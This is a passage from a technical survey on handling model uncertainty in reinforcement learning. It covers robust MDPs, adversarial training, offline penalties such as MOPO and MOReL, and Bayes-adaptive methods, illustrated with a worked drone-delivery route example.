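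The evidence that the error grows is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The translation into body positions is imperfect, but it worked well when the simulator received new observations, so it probably does not explain the growth. The attractor appears in two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, which the paper treats as observations, not definitive findings. The experiments covered one family of simulators and did not measure how much worse the resulting policies became. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve the problem, and that these models have to represent states differently.

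### Counting the experience behind a prediction

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much experience supports a prediction. A simulator's training data may include many examples of a scene and of an action, but none of the two together. The simulator can still make a sharp prediction for that combination, so measures based on the prediction's spread miss the gap in the data.

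One study compared its method, the Lucid World Model, with seventeen other uncertainty measures on four learned simulators. In one test, the researchers opened a maze door that had been shut during training. They scored each measure by how often it was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view, where guessing would give 50%. The Lucid World Model scored 77% to 96%. Most of the others scored below 50%, because the new room had familiar walls and was easy for the simulators to predict. An ensemble of separately trained Dreamer simulators scored only 21%.

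In a second test, random actions gradually replaced the policy's own actions in simulated rollouts. The new measure rose more than any other in every comparison, although it rose by only 15% on one simulator of the game Crafter. These tests show that the measure responds to unfamiliar situations, but not that a given value corresponds to a given size of error, which calibration would require.

The method applies to simulators that describe the next state by choosing among a fixed number of classes. It reads the network's raw outputs as amounts of evidence for the classes. If the total evidence is S, the doubt about the step is

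u = W/(W + S), with W = 2.

In the ideal case, S is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state. The doubt is 1 with no experience and falls to 0.2 after eight tries. The standard Dreamer design is equivalent to assuming 198 tries of every action in every state. A neural network does not count tries, so training includes a penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero wherever the data do not support it.

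The method then multiplies together the trust in each step, which is roughly 1 − u. Ten steps with a doubt of 5% each leave a trust of 0.60. One further step with a doubt of 80% reduces it to 0.12, and later steps cannot raise it. This addresses the failure in *Biased Dreams*, because a rollout that returns to familiar states keeps its low trust, provided that the simulator's doubt rose when the rollout left those states.

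During training, the policy gives less weight to the untrusted part of a rollout and relies more on a separate network's estimate of the state's value. This protection is limited because the value estimate also reflects the simulator's errors. Wen and colleagues prove that, for fixed levels of doubt, it converges to the policy's value in the simulator.

In a test with a walking robot, the measure raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the usual measure of the prediction's spread raised none. In another test, the agent turned around whenever its uncertainty stayed high for three frames. Starting in a dead end whose walls the team had repainted after training, it reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without the rule. This compares only one run with the rule and one without, and the new paint triggered the alarm, since the layout had not changed. If the goal had been in the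 repainted dead end, the same rule would probably have delayed the agent.

### The objection from structural error

All of these checks assume that a wrong model can still give useful probabilities. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) dispute this for nonlinear models. If the model is perfect and only the starting state is uncertain, an ensemble can turn that uncertainty into sound probabilities. They argue that if the equations are even slightly wrong, an ensemble can no longer do this, and its probabilities may be unfit for decisions.

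Suppose, for example, that a model predicts each value of a quantity from the last by the rule x → 4x(1 − x), while the real process also multiplies the result by (1 − 0.02x), lowering it by at most 2%. The starting value is known to lie between 0.299 and 0.301. After two steps from 0.3, the model gives 0.538 and the real value is 0.542. After six steps, an ensemble of model runs started across the known range covers 0.26 to 0.39, while the real value lies between 0.72 and 0.79. Adding ensemble members would only sample the same wrong range more densely.

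Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, reply that the objection argues by analogy from simple examples to large scientific models, and that differences between the two may limit how far the conclusion carries over. Other critics add that the objection would also count against almost every useful scientific model, since almost all are nonlinear and somewhat wrong. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith answer that structural error limits in principle how good probability forecasts can be when a model is structurally unstable, meaning that a small change in its equations can greatly change its behaviour.

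The disagreement is therefore partly about which models are unstable in this way, and over what period. The weather results are good evidence that imperfect models can give usable probabilities for several days ahead. Forecasters can measure the errors every day and adjust the spread, so they do not have to derive those probabilities from the equations alone. The objection is stronger where nobody can measure the errors, as with a forecast for decades ahead or a simulator of a drone that has not yet flown.

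### What a verification record can establish

A good record supports the stated uncertainty for conditions like those in the record, but it often contains fewer independent observations than its size suggests. Adamov and colleagues used 112 forecast start times from eight separate weeks, so they treated the start times as eight blocks when estimating the uncertainty of their results. Suppose the drone company has 4,000 short-route flights over ten seasons. Because all the flights in a season share the same loss rate, the standard error of the average loss rate is about 1.3 percentage points, rather than the roughly 0.3 points it would be if the flights were independent.

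The policy can also leave gaps in the flight records. The company learns whether the short route would destroy a drone only when it sends one that way, so if the policy avoids the route on windy days, the records will not show whether the forecasts for those days were too cautious. Wind instruments along the route could provide some of the missing data.

A model may be accurate over a long record because it relies on a relationship that later changes. ACE2.5-ERA5 reproduced the warming from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05 degrees. McGibbon and colleagues then held its carbon dioxide input at the 1940 level while still supplying the observed ocean temperatures. The model's warming from 1980 to 2019 fell to about half the observed amount. This reduction is too large to be physical, because a warming ocean should also warm the land. The model had learned to use carbon dioxide as a shortcut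 for the warming trend. Comparison with the historical record could not reveal this, because carbon dioxide and ocean temperatures had risen together.

Such experiments can expose some errors before conditions change, but they cannot rule out others. Thompson and Smith argue that modellers should either provide information adequate for the real-world question or explain why today's models cannot. If the company opens a route in a city where it has no flight records, it should tell its managers that nobody has checked the 4% figure there.

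## Training a policy for the worst plausible model

Testing can rule out some models, but more than one usually remains plausible. The drone company may have to train its policy before it knows whether the coming season's loss rate will be 2% or 12%. Robust reinforcement learning trains the policy to do as well as possible in whichever plausible model is worst for it.

### The robust Bellman equation

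Satia and Lave published the first paper on this problem in 1973. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the most widely used version in 2005. In a robust MDP with uncertainty set U, the aim is to find

max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P),

where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. This is like a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the most damaging model in the set.

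The ordinary Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The robust version uses the least favourable average:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here U(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions of the next state s′ after action a in state s. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

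Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Leaving out the reward and the discount, the action is worth 6.8. If the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from this one, the worst moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the value to 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8. If another action leads to a state worth 6 for certain, the ordinary policy chooses the first action and the robust policy chooses the second.

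Finding the worst distribution takes little compute, because the computer only has to sort the states by value and take probability away from the highest-valued ones. For S states, this and several similar calculations take time proportional to at most S log S, according to *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026).

The reductions compound over a rollout. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the simulator never predicts a crash. The policy's value is then 100. If the set allows a 1% chance of a crash at every step, with no reward afterwards, the value falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. With a 10% chance, it falls to about 9. A robust policy therefore behaves as if its horizon were shorter.

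For the drone's two routes, the worst model is the one with the highest loss rate. If the set includes a 12% loss rate, the short route's worst-case value is −3.2 or less, so the policy takes the sheltered route. It takes the short route only if every loss rate in the set is below 3.64%. A policy with memory could try the short route and switch after a few losses, but in a season with a 12% loss rate, each trial would return 9.2 less on average than the sheltered route, so the policy with the best guarantee, 6 per flight, never tries it.

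### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately at each state. This is valid only if the set is rectangular, which means any plausible distribution at one state can occur together with any plausible distribution at another. Most applications also let the worst case differ between actions in the same state, with no constraint linking them.

Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that approximating this return is NP-hard too. The best policy may need to remember past transitions, because the first few can reveal which model is true. Grand-Clément also proves that if a convex set is not rectangular across states, the equation gives the wrong answer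 for some choice of rewards, discount factor and starting state.

Though convenient, a rectangular set combines dangers that cannot occur together. Suppose the short route has ten stretches, each with a loss rate of 0.2% in normal weather and 1.2% in a storm, and a storm never covers more than one stretch. The true worst case is one stormy stretch and nine normal ones, for a total loss rate of 3.0%. The short route is then worth 6.7 and is the right choice. A rectangular set allows storms on all ten stretches at once, which raises the loss rate to 11.4% and lowers the value to −2.5.

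Rigter describes a model that avoids this, called "lightning does not strike twice", in which only a limited number of probabilities can depart from their normal values. Another option is a single budget for the total error, which *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives as an example of a non-rectangular set. Such restrictions make the policy less cautious but the calculation harder, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) points out. The drone company can easily avoid this difficulty by including in the state whether the flight has already met a storm, and ruling out a second one in the worst case.

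### Choosing the size of the set

Suppose a procedure for building a set of models from data produces a set that contains the true model 95% of the time. Then the robust policy's true expected return is at least the calculated worst case with a probability of at least 95%, because the return in the true model cannot be lower than the minimum over a set that contains it.

Suppose the company has flown the short route 200 times this season and lost 4 drones. It can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 4.5%, which is too high for the robust policy to choose that route. After 800 flights and 16 losses, the limit falls to about 3.0%, and the robust policy switches to the short route. The observed loss rate is 2% in both cases, so the decision changes only because the extra flights narrow the set of plausible loss rates.

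That calculation assumes that the rate stays the same, so the company cannot use it for next season. It can instead use conformal prediction, which sets the limit from held-out records without assuming a particular distribution. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) recommends calibrating the size of the set in a similar way, because a small set may protect too little and a large one may be too cautious. If the next season is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten recorded ones, its loss rate will be no higher than the highest on record with probability at least 10/11, or 91%. A set that extends to that highest rate includes 12%. To exclude the two bad seasons, the company has to stop at the eighth-lowest rate, which lowers the guarantee to 8/11, or 73%. Ten seasons are too few to support the short route with any confidence.

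Forecast errors are more plentiful. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) divides each past error by the uncertainty predicted for that day and sets the radius at a high quantile of these ratios. Suppose 95% of gust errors were smaller than 2.5 times the ensemble's spread. With a mean forecast of 10 metres per second and a spread of 2, the set extends to 15, below the drone's limit of 16. With a spread of 3, it extends to 17.5, so the policy takes the sheltered route.

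The right coverage depends on the stakes. If the 5% of errors outside the set are all strong gusts, the drone's loss rate could reach 5% on days that look safe, above the break-even point of 3.64%. The company therefore needs to cover more than 96.4% of the possible gusts. Theoretical formulas for the radius, however, are often too cautious, so *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points to alternatives such as resampling the data or choosing the radius on held-out cases.

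### Choosing its shape

The measure of distance determines which errors the set can contain. With total variation distance, a radius of 0.0164 around the simulator's 2% reaches the break-even loss rate. With relative entropy, the required radius is about 0.0055. But relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability in the simulator. If the simulator never loses a drone, a set of any finite radius therefore contains only models that never lose one.

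Relative entropy can also make the set too wide. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest non-zero probability in the original model, the policy plans for the worst possible path. For a 2% loss rate, this radius is 3.9, and the set then includes a model in which every drone is lost.

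Errors in different quantities may be related, but a box ignores this because it gives each quantity its own range. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mainly uses ellipsoids for the estimated values of different actions. An ellipsoid can leave out the corners of the box, where all the estimates are at their extremes at the same time.

### Penalties in place of a fixed limit

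A fixed set treats a model just inside the boundary as fully plausible and one just outside as impossible. Hansen and Sargent's relative-entropy penalty, known as multiplier preferences, has no such boundary. For a single original model p̂, the value of an action is

−λ log Σ p̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ).

For next states worth 10, 6 and 0, with the same probabilities as before, this gives 6.0 when λ is 10 and 5.1 when λ is 5. The value approaches the ordinary average of 6.8 as λ grows and the worst outcome, 0, as λ falls towards zero.

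The penalty is less strict than a fixed limit at the same loss rate. With λ = 100, the penalised version narrowly accepted the drone's short route, at a worst loss rate of 5.8%. With a fixed set ending at 5.8%, the route's value would be 3.6, too low to accept.

### Training against an adversary

Solving the robust Bellman equation exactly is practical only for small problems. For neural network policies, Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. A second network, the adversary, applies limited force to the simulated robot and is rewarded for lowering the policy's return. Training alternates between the two networks. RARL concentrates on the disturbances that currently lower the policy's return most, whereas domain randomization trains for average performance across many disturbances.

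The limit on the adversary's force acts as the uncertainty set, and the policy and adversary networks need careful balancing. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust methods with a common set of tests, limited the adversary to 5 newtons for simulated running robots. For a maze and a car-racing task, it also delayed the adversary's start and switched it off in a quarter of cases, presumably because a strong adversary early on can stop the policy from learning anything.

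In other versions, the adversary alters what the policy observes. In ATLA, it makes small changes to the sensor readings, which is closer to a faulty wind gauge than to a gust.

### Penalising or stopping uncertain rollouts

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns entirely from recorded data. This makes model exploitation especially likely because there are no new trials to correct the model. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, shaped how later work deals with this problem.

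MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, trains several networks on the data and starts short rollouts from recorded states. It then replaces each predicted reward r with

r − λu,

where u measures uncertainty about the prediction. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error, a policy's penalised return can never exceed its real one, so exploiting the model gains nothing. The difficulty is that nobody knows the effect of the error. The original method used the largest noise level that any of the networks predicted, while a later version used the disagreement between them.

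Suppose the networks' estimates of the loss rate on the short route average 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The route's value then has a standard deviation of 1.1. Its penalised value is 6.7 with λ = 1 and 5.6 with λ = 2, so the choice of λ determines the route. If all the networks trained on good seasons, their estimates agree and the penalty disappears.

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, instead moves the simulated agent to a final state with a very low reward wherever the networks disagree by more than a threshold. This amounts to an uncertainty set that contains a single prediction in familiar situations and the low-reward final state everywhere else. If a drone policy were trained this way, any gust much stronger than those in the logs would count as a crash.

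Later methods kept both ideas. Infoprop stops rollouts when its networks disagree, and SPiDR, a recent method for safe robot control, adds a penalty for disagreement to the predicted cost of breaking a safety limit. RAMBO (Rigter et al., 2022) combines offline learning with RARL by making the simulator the adversary. It adjusts the simulator to lower the policy's return, while a second training term keeps the simulator consistent with the recorded data. That term doesn't constrain the simulator away from the data, so the simulator becomes pessimistic there without any explicit measure of uncertainty.

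### How robust methods perform under disturbances

RobustRLlib gives the broadest recent comparison. Chen and colleagues trained 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, then tested the policies under 220 disturbances, such as wind, altered gravity, weaker motors and more friction. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to expert performance or a similar reference.

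The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 under the strongest. For the running robots, the mildest disturbances changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew.

Part of that lead has nothing to do with robustness, because some robust methods build on better standard algorithms. Comparing each method with the algorithm it builds on gives smaller gains:

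| Type of method | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online, trained in disturbed simulators | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Online, with a changed learning rule | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline, with a changed learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, with a generative model | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Offline, with altered data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

The third and last rows each include results from only one method. Neither row includes RAMBO because it had no matching standard algorithm. Some of the online gains may also come from longer training, since ATLA trained for about 5 million steps and the standard algorithm it builds on trained for 2 million.

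In a separate set of tests on a one-legged hopping robot, domain randomization did best against delays and changes in physics, while a version of ATLA with memory did best against errors in observations and actions. Methods did not reliably perform best against the disturbances they were designed for.

Scores fell most when Chen and colleagues altered physics, timing and other conditions together. The strongest online and offline methods both dropped below half of their undisturbed scores. Delays alone reduced the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. An uncertainty set that covers only masses and friction would offer little protection against delays.

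A policy can also score well and still behave unsafely. In a simulated drawer-opening task, policies trained with domain randomization and with SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of trials. The SPiDR policy kept joint strain within the limit in 84% of trials, while the domain randomization policy never did.

### Correcting the errors that change decisions

The 220 disturbances do not include ordinary conditions, so those averages do not show how much performance a robust policy loses when the simulator is accurate. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, measured this loss for supply-chain decisions. They object that worst-case training can cause "policy collapse", in which a policy gives up high-reward risky actions along with low-reward ones.

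Their method first retrains the simulator to reduce its errors, using a second model to give extra weight to the actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts worst. This is meant to keep small errors from reversing the ranking of two actions. But the weights depend on the size of the error, so they do not directly single out the errors that cause reversals.

The policy then trains on groups of slightly altered states. Within each group, it learns to favour actions with a higher predicted reward than the group's average. Comparing with the average means the policy can keep a risky action if it usually earns a high reward.

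Cao and colleagues tested the policies on three sets of order records, using a score that adds profit and on-time delivery, each scaled from 0 to 1. On the largest set, Sim2Act scored 1.123 in ordinary conditions, and Sim2Dec, the method it builds on, scored 1.103. With added noise, Sim2Act scored 1.122 and Sim2Dec 1.034. Sim2Act also scored higher in ordinary conditions on the other two sets, so in these tests robustness did not measurably reduce ordinary performance.

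The gain in the worst cases was smaller. In the worst 5% of cases on the largest set, Sim2Dec's score fell from 0.67 to 0.53 when noise was added, while Sim2Act scored 0.61 with the same noise. Some of the tests used the same kind of noise as the training, and all of them used recorded orders. The results are evidence that the method helps against small random errors, but they provide little evidence about a change as large as the drone's bad season.

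### The charge of over-caution

Whether the drone's robust policy is too cautious depends on how often bad seasons occur. The two routes earn the same on average when 16.4% of seasons are bad. If one season in five is bad, the sheltered route is also better on average. If one in ten is bad, the short route earns 6.7 on average, and the robust policy earns 0.7 less per flight. But the robust policy takes the sheltered route even if a 12% season comes once in a thousand years, as long as 12% is in the set.

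Defenders of robust training can reply that much of the excess caution comes from badly chosen sets. In the ten-stretch example, the worst case became reasonable once the set excluded simultaneous storms. RobustRLlib also gives some support, because the robust methods had their largest lead under the mildest disturbances, although part of that lead came from stronger underlying algorithms.

Minimax regret, a different objective, can also reduce caution. It compares a policy with the best possible policy for each model and minimises the largest shortfall. Always taking the sheltered route has a largest shortfall of 1.8, which occurs in good seasons. Taking the short route on a random 16.4% of flights lowers the largest shortfall to 1.5, which is the same in good and bad seasons. Rigter considers this objective less conservative because the policy has to do nearly as well as possible in every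 model. In bad seasons, however, the drone company's average earnings would fall from 6 to 4.5 per flight.

None of these changes lets the policy respond to how often bad seasons occur, so robust training still ignores the company's estimate of one in five. This is a drawback if the company trusts the estimate, but it may be an advantage if the estimate is little more than a guess.

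## Training a policy on a probability distribution over models

Bayesian reinforcement learning starts from the estimate that robust training ignores, that one season in five is bad, and revises it after every flight.

### Adding the belief to the state

In an ordinary MDP, the policy chooses an action from the current state s. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state also includes a belief b, the current probability of each candidate model. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, store the history of states and actions instead, which determines the belief. The Bellman equation becomes

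V(s, b) = max over a of Σ P_b(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b′)].

P_b is the probability of the next state s′, averaged over the models with weights given by the belief b. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after the transition to s′. Later decisions start from b′, so the value of an action includes the benefit of the information it provides, and the designer needs no separate rule for exploration.

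A policy that solves this equation is called Bayes-optimal. No other policy has a higher expected return when the true model is drawn from the prior, the initial belief. In any one model, it can do no better than the optimal policy for that model.

### The drone over a season

For the drone, the belief is a single number, the probability that the season is bad, which starts at 20%. Each lost drone multiplies the odds of a bad season by 12/2 = 6, and each safe flight multiplies them by 88/98, or about 0.9. About 17 safe flights offset one loss.

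With only one flight to make, the short route is worth 5.6 and the policy declines it. Over a longer season, the company could fly the short route until the first loss and then switch to the sheltered route for good. If the loss rate is p, the expected number of short flights out of n is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p, and each earns 4 − 110p more than a sheltered flight. Averaging over good and bad seasons, the total advantage over always taking the sheltered route is

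72(1 − 0.98ⁿ) − 15.33(1 − 0.88ⁿ).

The advantage is −0.40 for one flight and −0.65 for three. It becomes positive, just barely, at six flights and reaches 47 at 100.

The changing belief explains this pattern. Three safe flights lower the estimated loss rate from 4% to 3.53%, just under the break-even rate of 3.64%, after which the short route is better even for a single flight. A loss on the first flight raises the estimate to 8%, and the short route is then worth only 1.2. The first three flights therefore lose money on average, and the later ones must recover that loss.

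Over a season of 100 flights, the average earnings per flight are:

| Rule | Good season | Bad season | Average over seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sheltered | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Always short | 7.80 | −3.20 | 5.60 |
| Short until the first loss | 6.78 | 5.23 | 6.47 |

Stopping at the first loss is a crude rule, because even in a good season the company would give up the short route after an average of 43 flights. After 19 safe flights and one loss, the estimated loss rate is 3.63%, still below break-even, so a Bayes-optimal policy would continue. Even that policy would average less than the 7.44 of a company that knew in advance which kind of season was coming.

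### Approximating the Bayes-optimal policy

Larger problems are much harder because the belief covers the transition probabilities of every state and action, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes a common shortcut called the mean MDP. The agent averages the models once, plans as if the belief would never change, and updates the belief only after acting.

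For the drone, this shortcut fails completely. At an estimated 4%, the policy declines the short route. The sheltered route provides no information about losses, so the estimate stays at 4% and the policy declines every time. Ma and Lee's method makes up for this by replacing the predicted reward r with

(1 − u)r + uE,

where E measures the uncertainty about an action's outcome, and u rises from 0 to 1 with that uncertainty. This is the opposite of MOPO's penalty. It suits problems in which mistakes are cheap, but a drone policy trained this way would seek out unfamiliar gusts.

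Guez and colleagues keep the changing belief and approximate the planning by sampling. Their algorithm, BAMCP, simulates many possible futures and records the results in a tree of actions and outcomes. It draws one model from the current belief at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. It does not need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the sampling has the same effect. In 10,000 simulated first flights on the short route, about 8,000 use the 2% model and lose 160 drones, while 2,000 use the 12% model and lose 240. Of the simulations that continue after a loss, 60% therefore use the 12% model, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

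With enough simulations, BAMCP's plan converges to the Bayes-optimal one. On four standard test problems, BAMCP had the highest average reward of the methods compared, although its lead on one was negligible. The search has to run again before every action, and it had up to 1.5 seconds per step in the tests, which is a long time for a drone that has to respond to a gust of wind.

With domain randomization, a policy can learn during training to infer which model it faces and adapt to it, if the developer draws one model per episode and gives the policy memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces this approach from an early algorithm, RL², to Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Such a policy reacts quickly once deployed, but its belief about which model it faces is hidden in the network's internal state, where engineers cannot easily check it.

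Both methods need a distribution to draw models from. When engineers learn the simulator from data, they usually approximate the posterior (the distribution over models given the data) with an ensemble of N networks. Each network gets a probability of 1/N. The policy trains only on these networks, so it cannot learn to respond to a bad season if they were all trained on data from good ones.

### When no candidate is right

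Suppose the real loss rate is 5%, while the company's only candidates are still 2% and 12%. The short route is then worth 4.5, and the sheltered route is the right choice. Suppose the company also learns the outcomes of 400 flights on the short route, whether its own or another operator's, and 20 of them, exactly 5%, end in a loss. Bayes' rule then gives the 2% model a probability of 99.8%, so the policy takes the short route and earns 1.5 less per flight than it would on the sheltered route.

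The belief eventually favours the 2% model because that model is closer to the truth. The relative entropy of the true distribution is 0.0163 from the 2% model and 0.0289 from the 12% model. Each flight therefore lowers the log odds of a bad season by an average of 0.0127, the difference between the two. Random variation from flight to flight is much larger, so it takes many flights to become confident. The probability that the belief favours the short route is about 72% after 400 flights, 83% after 1,000 and 97% after 4,000.

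The 2% model remains closer for any true rate below about 5.67%, but the short route is the wrong choice for any rate above 3.64%. If the true rate is between these figures, more data make the company more confident in the wrong decision. Relative entropy measures how well a model predicts the outcomes, but not the consequences of its errors.

Berk described this behaviour in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version for independent observations from a fixed distribution. If the prior excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. The theorem requires the prior to put enough probability near that candidate and the set of candidates not to be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified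 Models*, gave examples in which weaker assumptions are not enough.

The width of the posterior is unreliable too. When a model is misspecified, its posterior variance no longer matches the lowest variance an unbiased estimate could have, according to the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022). A company therefore cannot treat a narrow posterior as evidence that its model is right.

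When a policy learns only from its own flights, its choices determine what data it gets. An unlucky run of early losses could make it switch permanently to the sheltered route. It would then earn 6, the best available, while still overestimating the danger. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) defines such a steady state as one where the policy is optimal given the belief, and the belief favours the models that best fit the data the policy produces. The short route with a belief in 2% and the sheltered route with a belief in 12% are both steady states for the drone.

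In one of their examples, a worker does not realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are harder to find, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. More experimentation does not reliably correct such errors. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) finds that misspecified beliefs can stay wrong, and depend on the agent's own actions, even if the agent never stops experimenting. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that in many learning problems, a decision maker who ignores the future can only settle on an action from such a steady state.

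### Tempering, richer models and rejection

Tempering gives each observation less weight, so the false certainty builds more slowly. The company raises the likelihood, the probability of the data under each model, to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, ten flights count as one. After 20 losses in 400 flights, the bad-season probability is then 13% instead of 0.2%. But the estimated loss rate is 3.3%, so the policy still takes the short route, and with enough flights a fixed power leads to the same wrong model. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) studies how a wider family of posteriors, which includes tempered ones, behaves with large amounts of data.

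Widening the set of candidates works better here. Suppose the company allows every loss rate between 0 and 100%, with a prior that has the same 4% mean and counts as much as 25 earlier flights with one loss. After L losses in n flights, the estimate is

(1 + L)/(25 + n).

At first this behaves almost the same as the two-model version. The estimated loss rate is 3.57% after three safe flights, or 7.7% after a loss on the first flight. But after 20 losses in 400 flights the estimate is 4.9%, and the policy correctly chooses the sheltered route. The wider set of models would still not capture losses that cluster on gusty afternoons.

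The company can also test each candidate separately, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other and cannot show that they are all poor. If the loss rate were 2%, the chance of 20 or more losses in 400 flights would be about 1 in 5,000. If it were 12%, the chance of 20 or fewer would be about 1 in 700,000. The company can therefore reject both models, even though one of them has a posterior probability of 99.8%. If it repeats the test after every flight, it needs a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

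### Offline training without a penalty

Penalties like MOPO's are common in offline reinforcement learning. Ni, Derman and colleagues tried to do without them in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (ICML 2026). Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory to maximise its average return over an ensemble of 100 learned models.

They first illustrated the idea with a two-armed bandit, a game in which each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability. The recorded data contained only one arm, which paid half the time. The learned models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unrecorded arm. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, a policy always pulled the recorded arm, however good the unrecorded one was. Over its 100 pulls, the Bayesian policy briefly tried the unrecorded arm and then stayed with whichever arm seemed better. It earned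 slightly less than the penalised policy when the unrecorded arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

Removing the penalty in larger problems exposes another source of error. When a simulated rollout ends after H steps, training adds an estimate Q of all the reward still to come:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ.

A separate network estimates Q, and its estimates tend to be too high because the policy tends to choose actions whose value the network overestimates. With γ = 0.99, the estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 90% after 10 steps but only 8% after 256. Long rollouts therefore reduce overestimation, even though errors in the simulated states build up. Earlier methods typically used rollouts of 1 to 20 steps to limit that build-up and relied on penalties to control overestimation.

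NEUBAY ends a rollout only when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, or when the rollout reaches the full length of the task. It uses a single network throughout each rollout, since each network represents one hypothesis about the real system. The networks also use layer normalization, which rescales their internal signals and limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

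On 21 of the 23 tasks with a maximum length of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues shortened rollouts by stopping them at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation.

### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

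Ni and colleagues tested the method on 33 datasets from four groups of simulated tasks. These are the average scores:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, object manipulation | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, maze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY trailed the best conservative method in every group, but it set new records on 7 individual datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its results depended heavily on the quality and variety of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets that covered a moderate range of situations, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range.

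Adding a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks, while a large one lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one hopping dataset, a moderate penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0. NEUBAY's own failures in the mazes came mainly from sparse rewards. The agent gets no signal until it reaches the goal, and it often stayed near the start or ran into walls.

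Memory, which lets the policy adapt after deployment, mattered less than the theory would suggest, except in the mazes. Without it, the D4RL locomotion average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 and the NeoRL average rose slightly, but the maze score fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Ni and colleagues suggest that a policy can often learn enough about a walking robot's model from a single observation, whereas it needs time to discover a maze's layout. The locomotion results are therefore better evidence for long rollouts than for Bayesian adaptation.

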